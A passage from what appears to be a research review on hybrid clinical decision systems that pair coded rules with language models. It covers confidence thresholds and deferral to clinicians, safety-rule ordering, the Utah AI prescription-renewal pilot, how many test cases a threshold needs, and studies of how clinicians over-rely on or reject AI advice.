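| 0 (all answers) | 100% | 81.5% | 370 |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 260 |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 89.5% | 191 |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 92.0% | 146 |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% | 73 |

Deferring every question would also cost 100, so a cutoff of 0.8 saves nothing, even though the model answers two thirds of the questions with 95% accuracy. This is because only about 84% of the answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are right. That roughly matches their stated confidence, so poor calibration is not the cause.

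GLiDE's calibration error was 2.0% overall, but it ranged from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge questions. A single cutoff would therefore give different error rates for different kinds of questions.

One kind of error can also be worse than the other. Missing a tumour, for example, is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary endoscopy. For yes-or-no questions, Allahyar and colleagues minimise the expected loss by acting on "yes" when its probability is at least *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance of a tumour is enough to justify the endoscopy.

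### The order of checks

Confidence should be the last thing a hybrid system checks. A sensible order is:

1. **Missing inputs.** If a missing fact could change the answer, ask for it.
2. **Absolute safety rules.** Remove any option that breaks one, however confident the model is.
3. **Guidelines.** If one gives a single clear recommendation for this patient, return that recommendation.
4. **Confidence.** If the model's confidence reaches the threshold for this kind of question, show its answer. Otherwise, defer to a clinician.

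The system checks for missing inputs first because models often decide cases that lack a necessary fact, as they did in the South Korean reimbursement study. It applies the safety rules next because a threshold only limits how often errors occur, and some errors are too serious to allow even rarely. When a guideline settles the case, the system doesn't need the model's confidence, though a clinician may still have good reason to depart from the guideline.

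The first two checks can overlap. Each safety rule should run as soon as the facts it needs are available. For example, if the record shows active bleeding but no weight, the system should still block apixaban at once.

For the 82-year-old, different questions stop at different checks:

| Question | Check that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which dose, if the note gives no weight? | Missing inputs | Ask for the weight |
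| Restart apixaban while the ulcer is bleeding? | Safety rules | Remove the option |
| Which dose, with every fact recorded? | Guidelines (here, the drug's label) | 2.5 mg twice daily |
| Where is the bleeding from, if the model gives an ulcer 67%? | Confidence | Defer to a clinician, who can arrange an endoscopy |
| When to restart after the bleed? | Confidence | Defer to a clinician, with the options listed |

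The restart date goes to a clinician whatever number the model gives, because without a reference answer nobody can choose a threshold for it.

### Rules before, beside and after the model

Designers can place rules before the model, beside it or after it, and each position catches different mistakes.

In *Medi-Gemma*, Quadri, Xue and colleagues (2026) put rules at the input and output of a wound care system. Before the model runs, code checks the clinician's question for a patient number. If it finds one, it sends the question to the part of the system that discusses individual patients. Otherwise, if the question contains words such as "how many" or "average", the code sends it to a part that calculates over the whole table of records. For a question about one patient, code also finds the latest visit and puts its measurements in the prompt. This step could have prevented the error with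 the 82-year-old's weight.

The routing rules and their gaps are easy to inspect. For example, a question about one patient's average healing rate contains a patient number, so it goes to the language model even though code would calculate the average better. Calculations done in code aren't fully deterministic either, because a language model writes the code for each one.

Medi-Gemma also replaces missing numbers with 0.0 for its dashboards, so an unmeasured wound could appear to have an area of zero, like one that has healed. The check for missing inputs should prevent this.

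After the model writes an answer, code searches it for warning words. "Crepitus" (a crackling under the skin that can indicate gas from a dangerous infection) puts the patient in the critical group, and "pus" puts them in the high-risk group. A second filter replaces answers that contain banned phrases. Keyword matching is predictable, but it can easily treat "no pus" as "pus" or miss a dangerous instruction in unfamiliar wording. Quadri and colleagues checked the system on simulated workflows and report no error rates, so the evidence shows that the parts work together but not that the advice is safer.

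ClinGuard relies mainly on rules after the model. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, designed it to check actions that a language model proposes, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility. The code checks, in this order:

- whether the model has permission to act and to see the data
- whether every claim points to a source in the record
- whether the action follows the hospital's and the insurer's policies
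- whether the plan is complete and consistent
- how risky the action is, and who is responsible for it

The code can then approve the action, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person. It replaces vague terms with measurements where it can. For example, it could define "hemodynamic instability" as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. When a model has to interpret free text instead, low confidence leads to revision or review.

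Wu and colleagues give 0.9 as an example of a confidence cutoff in ClinGuard and describe it as a conservative starting default. By Chow's rule, 0.9 is the right cutoff when an error is ten times as bad as a deferral. That cutoff might suit a draft referral, but it seems low for a change of medication. Wu and colleagues would set higher cutoffs for irreversible or urgent actions and tune each one in silent trials (shadow deployment). Hospitals could not change certain rules, including the rule that unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.

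The tuning is still a proposal. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated ClinGuard on past hospital records but have not used it in live care. They propose a pilot at Duke University. Because ClinGuard coordinates care rather than giving clinical advice, even a successful pilot would provide only indirect evidence about treatment recommendations.

Placing rules beside a model means applying both to the same case and comparing or combining the results. In *From engineering principles to healthcare practice*, Domingues (2026) describes a hybrid close to this design, which combines guideline and safety rules with statistical models. On cancer registry data and intensive care records, the hybrid cut the share of contraindicated recommendations from 18% to 6%. Domingues reports this in the abstract as a 78% reduction, but it is about 67%.

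This is the best measured result of the three, but the abstract doesn't mention a language model, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to one. Rules that block every contraindication should leave none, so the remaining 6% probably arose because the hybrid lacked some of the rules or some of the facts needed to apply them.

| Position of the rules | Mistake they can prevent | Mistake they can't prevent | Evidence |
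|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Working from an out-of-date record | A wrong conclusion from the right facts | Medi-Gemma: simulated workflows, no error rates |
| Beside the model | Advice that contradicts a coded rule | An error the rules and the model share | Domingues: tested on two large datasets, without a language model |
| After the model | An action that breaks a policy | Leaving out the best option | ClinGuard: demonstrated on past records, live use only proposed |

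A system can apply rules both before and after the model with little delay, since most rules run in a fraction of a second. For apixaban, code could fetch the patient's latest weight before the model runs and then check the dose in the finished plan against the drug's label.

### Asking for a fact or passing the case on

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models can choose for themselves between answering, asking for another fact and deferring to a clinician. The study gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra 200 situations, made by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients.

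At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was visible, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more information in half. No more information existed, but the researchers hadn't told the models that, so some of the requests may have been reasonable.

Yang and Wu tested Qwen both with the three choices and with a simpler version that allowed only a diagnosis or abstention. The figures in the second column are calculated from the changes they report.

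| | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses given | 137 | 108 |
| Right | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong | 32 | 30 |
| Coverage | 68.5% | 54% |
| Selective risk | 23% | 28% |

Offering more choices avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the 105 right ones, and it also produced some new right and wrong diagnoses. The system answered less often and was no more accurate when it did. With *D* = 1 and *E* = 20, both versions would have a total penalty of about 700, compared with 200 for sending every case to a clinician who is always right.

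Qwen was also not clearly better at choosing questions than random selection. It reached the right diagnosis 43.8% of the time after a question it had picked and 38.1% after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. This favours having code identify missing facts wherever a guideline lists the facts it needs. The study is small and its patients are synthetic. The researchers also turned off GPT's reasoning, so stronger settings might do better.

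A system can supply useful information with the cases it defers. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) presents a system that reads spinal scan reports and decides whether each describes a narrowing at particular points in the spine. It gives a probability *p* that the narrowing is present and calculates its confidence as 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, so it defers cases with probabilities near 50% first. With each deferred case, it supplies its prediction, the best reason to think the narrowing is present and the best reason to doubt it.

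In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. When their answer differed from the model's, they saw its guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. However, none specialised in spinal disorders. The guidance also appeared only after a disagreement, so it could not correct an error that the participant and the model shared. The model was a derivative of Llama 2, now several generations old, but sending reasons for and against would work with any model.

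*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows what a threshold can achieve with real notes. The study used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, to predict which combination of drugs doctors at two groups of Ugandan clinics had prescribed to children. The model first compared its suggestions with the prescriptions for 50 patients and revised its own instructions over 15 rounds.

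The researchers then kept the five best versions of the instructions. With each version, the model lists three drug combinations for a new patient. The first gets a value of 0.85, the second 0.11 and the third 0.04, and a combination that appears twice in a list gets both values. The confidence in a combination is the weighted average of its values across the five lists.

| Confidence at least | Cohort A: agreement with doctor | Cohort A: coverage | Cohort B: agreement with doctor | Cohort B: coverage |
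|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97% | 14% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 33% | 96% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 86% | 56% | 92% | 56% |
| All cases | 70% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

This signal clearly separates easy cases from hard ones. The abstract reports 95% agreement for the most confident half of cases and 99% for the most confident quarter, but these figures are from the better of the two cohorts. In the other cohort, agreement was 90% and 96%.

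Agreement with the prescribing doctor doesn't prove that the treatment was best, since drug supplies and prices also influenced the prescriptions. Rajesh and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, and write that the confidence score is not ready to be deployed as a rule for deferral.

A system can also pass a hard case to a stronger model before involving a clinician. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a cascade in which a small, cheap model answers first. If its confidence is too low, a larger model answers instead, and a second threshold determines whether a human expert takes over. On general and medical exam questions, the cascade was usually more accurate than a single model and cost less.

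Each handover needs its own threshold because the costs differ. Running a larger model may cost only a few cents, so even slight doubt can justify it, whereas a specialist's review costs much more. But if neither model has the endoscopy report, the second answer adds expense and perhaps false reassurance.

Asking the small model whether it needs help is unreliable without training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to overestimate what they can solve, and that prompting alone did not fix this. Rewarding correct self-assessment during training raised one small model's score (1 is perfect) from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics, but only from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. None of the tests involved patients.

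### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying this kind of routing with real patients under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only drugs on a fixed list of more than 170 entries, including apixaban.

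A request goes through these steps:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the bottle or an old label, and software reads the drug and dose and matches the name. If it can't, the request stops.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a prescription network, for a more recent prescription. A different dose or schedule sends the case to a physician.
4. The AI asks about the reason for the drug, its effects, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
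5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review. The order of steps is close to the one recommended above, with fixed limits and a search for missing facts before any judgement. But the conditions for the last step are vague. The AI must refer a case when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. The agreement gives no numbers for these thresholds, so an outsider can't tell what ratio of *E* to *D* they imply.

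Missing inputs are the more obvious weakness. Suppose the 82-year-old goes home and uses an old 5 mg bottle to request more apixaban. If the hospital has prescribed 2.5 mg, the third step should catch the difference. But if the hospital stopped the drug and issued no new prescription, the AI might have no record of the bleed unless the patient mentions it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The record would not supply every fact. According to a comment in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system can't.

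The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter of concern about the pilot on 20 April. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

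The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's undated progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the pilot after about three months, when it was still in its first phase. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the cases where its AI and the clinicians disagreed as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

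These early signs are reassuring, but a licensed practitioner authorised every prescription during that period. The safety record therefore reflects the work of both the AI and the clinicians, and can't show what would have happened without the review.

### How many cases a threshold needs

Checking the first 250 patients sounds thorough, but a run of cases without an error proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

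- (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases checked, with no errors | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, its error rate is probably below 1%, but it could still make nearly 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases. If the first phase in Utah were free of errors, an error rate of up to about 1.2% would still be plausible, even if the physicians could be relied on to notice every mistake.

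The same formula shows how much testing a dangerous decision needs. If clinicians are always right, using the model's answers is better on average only when the error rate of those answers is below *D*/*E*. A test with no errors needs about 3*E*/*D* cases to show this. That is 60 cases if an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, but 3,000 if it is 1,000 times as bad. A hospital that can't collect 3,000 cases should leave such decisions to clinicians.

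Only the cases the system answers count towards these totals. At 60% coverage, a hospital needs 500 cases to get 300 answers. It also needs enough answered cases from each important group of patients. If only 30 of the 300 answers are for patients over the age of 80, the true error rate for that group could plausibly be nearly 10% even if all 30 answers are correct.

The test cases must also be different from the ones used to choose the threshold, or some of its apparent success will be luck.

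Sampling after launch can miss a problem for months. Suppose Utah's system reaches its third phase and handles 1,000 renewals a month, 1% of them wrong. A 5% sample, or 50 renewals, has a 61% chance of including none of the ten or so errors. With a 10% sample, the chance is still 37%. Sampling more heavily from renewals near a threshold, or for drugs such as apixaban, would find serious errors sooner than a random sample of the same size.

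A threshold that passes its test can later become wrong if the patients change. In the epilepsy study, a cutoff of 0.85 kept 56% of cases in both cohorts, but the model disagreed with the doctor on 14% of those cases in the first cohort and 8% in the second. A hospital that moved the cutoff from the second group of clinics to the first would see nearly twice as many disagreements, and could not detect the increase by monitoring coverage, which would stay the same.

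Replacing the model can have a larger effect. On the general questions used to test GLiDE, 0.72% of GLiDE V1.2's answers were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 2.65% for Jev 1.14, an earlier decision model. A hospital that switched from GLiDE V1.2 to Jev 1.14 and kept a cutoff of 0.95 could have more than three times as many confident errors.

Hospitals should tie each threshold to a particular version of the model, the prompt and the guideline, and retest it when any of these changes. Retesting is quick if the hospital keeps a set of past cases with known answers and regularly adds recent ones. Between tests, staff can monitor coverage, the share of cases above the threshold, every day without waiting for outcomes. If coverage suddenly rises from 60% to 80%, the system can defer more cases to clinicians until someone finds the cause.

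Wu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for ClinGuard. If clinicians override its decisions too often, the hospital adjusts the threshold in a silent trial, and clinicians review the results before the new value takes effect. Wu and colleagues would also track near misses, because a hospital that looked only at overrides might loosen the threshold to stop complaints about unnecessary deferrals and not notice that some of those deferrals had been preventing harm.

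## How clinicians respond to the advice

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override a system, but the count doesn't show whether the clinicians were right. A hybrid system depends on clinicians to accept good advice, reject bad advice and decide well when the software offers none. Experiments suggest that they do this less reliably than designers tend to assume.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

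Trust is an attitude, such as a doctor's belief that a system is usually right. Reliance is what the doctor does with the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

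A doctor might not use a system they trust, perhaps because the clinic is running late, or might follow one they distrust because rejecting its advice means typing in a reason. A survey about trust therefore can't measure how often doctors make either mistake.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured physicians' trust in a model's reasoning and their intention to rely on its answer, and found that trust often did not lead to reliance. Physicians preferred the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model whose tool use they could verify, in 265 cases, but ranked its final answer as the one they would most readily act on in only 57.7% of those cases. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, they ranked its answer second or third 49 times.

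In the study, physicians trusted a wrong answer in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37 when the advice came from a comparison model that reasoned without tools. Combined, these errors were less common with o3. However, the rankings show only what physicians intended to do, and they might act differently with a patient waiting.

### Why clinicians override alerts

Researchers have studied responses to rule-based alerts for much longer than responses to language models. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

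An 80% override rate can reflect good or bad judgement. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts warn of a real danger, and two doctors each override 80 alerts. One accepts all 20 real warnings. The other accepts 20 alerts at random and so, on average, overrides 16 of the real warnings.

Someone has to review overrides to determine whether they were appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

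*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68.2%) appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Some of the remaining overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage.

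Overrides were much less defensible in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and reviewers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Most of these 85 involved patients whose kidney function had fallen briefly below a drug's cut-off or was fluctuating around it. The apixaban rule can cause the same problem when a patient weighs close to 60 kg. Rule writers could prevent some of these alerts by requiring a second measurement.

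The same study found that 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the kidney alerts and overrode 90.5% of them. Prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer had an average override rate of 70%. Alert fatigue could explain this pattern, but the 40 prescribers could also be treating patients whose long-standing kidney disease they already know about.

In many overrides, clinicians are postponing a decision rather than disagreeing with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. These are sensible steps, but the alert's log can't show whether anyone took them. Similarly, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common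 override reasons such as "Will monitor" were of little use for understanding alert fatigue.

The patient's history can also strongly affect whether clinicians follow an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would continue to do so. That is often reasonable, although these painkillers can cause bleeding after months of use.

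An override is weak evidence of carelessness. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several legitimate reasons for overrides, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing. The hospital should change a rule if clinicians keep giving the same good reason for overriding it. If reviewers keep finding bad reasons, removing less important alerts may help clinicians notice the rest. Evidence on harm is limited, because only five of the 44 studies in the 2025 review assessed clinical outcomes.

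### Following wrong advice

With rule-based alerts, the usual worry is that clinicians ignore good advice. With language models, researchers have worried more that clinicians follow bad advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references.

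The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half to receive recommendations without these errors. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
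|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the physicians did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three cases, where the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This suggests that the effect on those who read the wrong advice was larger.

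This training did not prevent automation bias in the trial, but that doesn't show that training is useless. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals with and without AI advice. It reports that incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

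Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

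| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers simulated the AI by choosing its suggestions themselves, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to a machine. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, which a real product normally would not be. Such frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious. If so, a product that was rarely wrong could mislead them even more when it did make a mistake.

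Fluent text from a language model might be especially persuasive, but people also follow bad advice from each other. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A junior doctor can mislead a colleague, but a faulty model can give the same wrong advice in many hospitals at once.

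Clinicians also reject good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians might have scored considerably higher if they had followed the model more often, though Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why they gained so little. Ineffective prompting and attachment to their first impression are plausible explanations.

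Warning doctors to be sceptical could make them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice. A hospital has to measure both effects. For example, it could have doctors review past cases with a mixture of right and wrong advice, then calculate how often they follow each kind.

### How the advice appears on the screen

An explanation can help a doctor find an error in a model's advice or make the error more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats.

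| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's answer correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
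| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. This lends some support to the FDA's recommendation that clinicians be able to review the basis for advice.

But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, which explains part of the gain. Among cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. GPT-4 was wrong on only five, seven and four of the 20 cases in the three formats, so the figures for wrong diagnoses are also based on very few cases. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones, and this experiment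 doesn't rule that out.

Radiologists shown a ranked list of five options often gave the first one as their answer even when it was wrong. This is a problem for software meant to show several options, because a ranking may work much like a recommendation. For the 82-year-old's restart date, software could list the options in date order and show which fact would favour each. Designers would still need to test whether doctors read past the first option.

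In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested advice that appears while the doctor is talking to the patient. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen subset, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider.

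The doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, but consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The diagnostic comparison favours the assistant because doctors working without it were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The study measured over-reliance unusually well because the assistant also generated suggestions during the unassisted consultations, where the doctors couldn't see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. So more than two thirds of the apparent over-reliance might have been the doctor and the model making the same mistake independently.

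The remaining 17 points may reflect the assistant's influence, but the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09). Studies that count only how often doctors agree with a wrong answer, including the radiology experiment, probably overstate how many of those errors the AI caused.

### When the model leaves the decision to the doctor

Hiding a model's advice when it is likely to be wrong might keep it from misleading doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. The cases came from real patients with pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these, or none of them. Each disease has its own standard treatment, so every case required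 three decisions, one for each disease.

The clinicians first handled three cases without AI, then six more with scores estimating how likely each disease was. The scores came from a conventional machine-learning model that used chest X-rays and patient records, not a language model. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see every score. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead them.

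The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could choose which scores to hide far more accurately than a real confidence signal could. The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Model deferred to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
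| Failed to treat a disease the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians who received the deferral message left 42% of the diseases untreated, about the same as those who saw wrong predictions and significantly more than the 31% without AI. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern. The 7-point difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI was not statistically significant, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy could have missed the change.

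The clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm before starting the cases with deferrals that one meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still visible for other diseases made those diseases come to mind more easily.

Sánchez reports a similar response to the absence of AI prompts in a small study of breast screening. Ten readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop might be smaller in practice.

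Jabbour and colleagues had no separate control group. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the later errors. The effect might also fade with familiarity. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

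Despite these limits, the result weakens the assumption that deferral to a clinician is safe. Estimates of the harm from deferral usually use the error rate of clinicians working alone. A hospital should instead measure that rate among clinicians who have just seen the deferral message, and count missed diseases separately from false alarms. Deferral still gave better results than showing wrong predictions in this study, which supports withholding doubtful answers, though less strongly than simulations suggest.

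Clinicians who use AI may also get less practice at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their centres introduced AI that points out growths during a colonoscopy. According to Sánchez, when the endoscopists worked without AI, they found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study only compared the three months before with the three months after, it can't exclude other causes, such as different patients. If AI use did cause the drop, a model that answers the easy cases could leave doctors out of practice for the hard ones.

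A better message might reduce the problem. Suppose a system tells the 82-year-old's doctor that the bleeding probably comes from an ulcer, and defers to the doctor on whether there is a tumour. The doctor could easily take this as a reason not to look for one. The system could instead state that it has not ruled out a tumour and point out that the patient has lost 10 kg since the spring. The spinal-scan pilot by Strong and colleagues gave reasons for and against a finding in this way, and its participants became more accurate. Nobody has shown that such messages would correct the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found.

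### What clinicians do outside experiments

Clinicians are already using language models while these questions remain unsettled. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in October 2026, of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and users submitted 270 million queries in total.

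About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Most of the experiments on wrong advice tested diagnosis, where there is usually a correct answer, so they provide less evidence about the questions clinicians ask most often, which include many grey-zone cases like the restart date.

The study also found that clinicians often asked about subjects outside their specialty. They have the most to learn from the software on these subjects, but they are also least able to notice its errors. In the ward study, for example, OpenEvidence left out stroke risk when it recommended restarting apixaban. A cardiologist would probably notice that omission, but a dermatologist might not. The usage figures don't show how often this happens, because the study did not examine how the answers affected patient care.

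Interviews give a better idea of how doctors check the answers. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Eight used AI every day and seven several times a week, mostly through free applications on their own devices. They most often used ChatGPT and the AI built into Amboss, a medical reference service.

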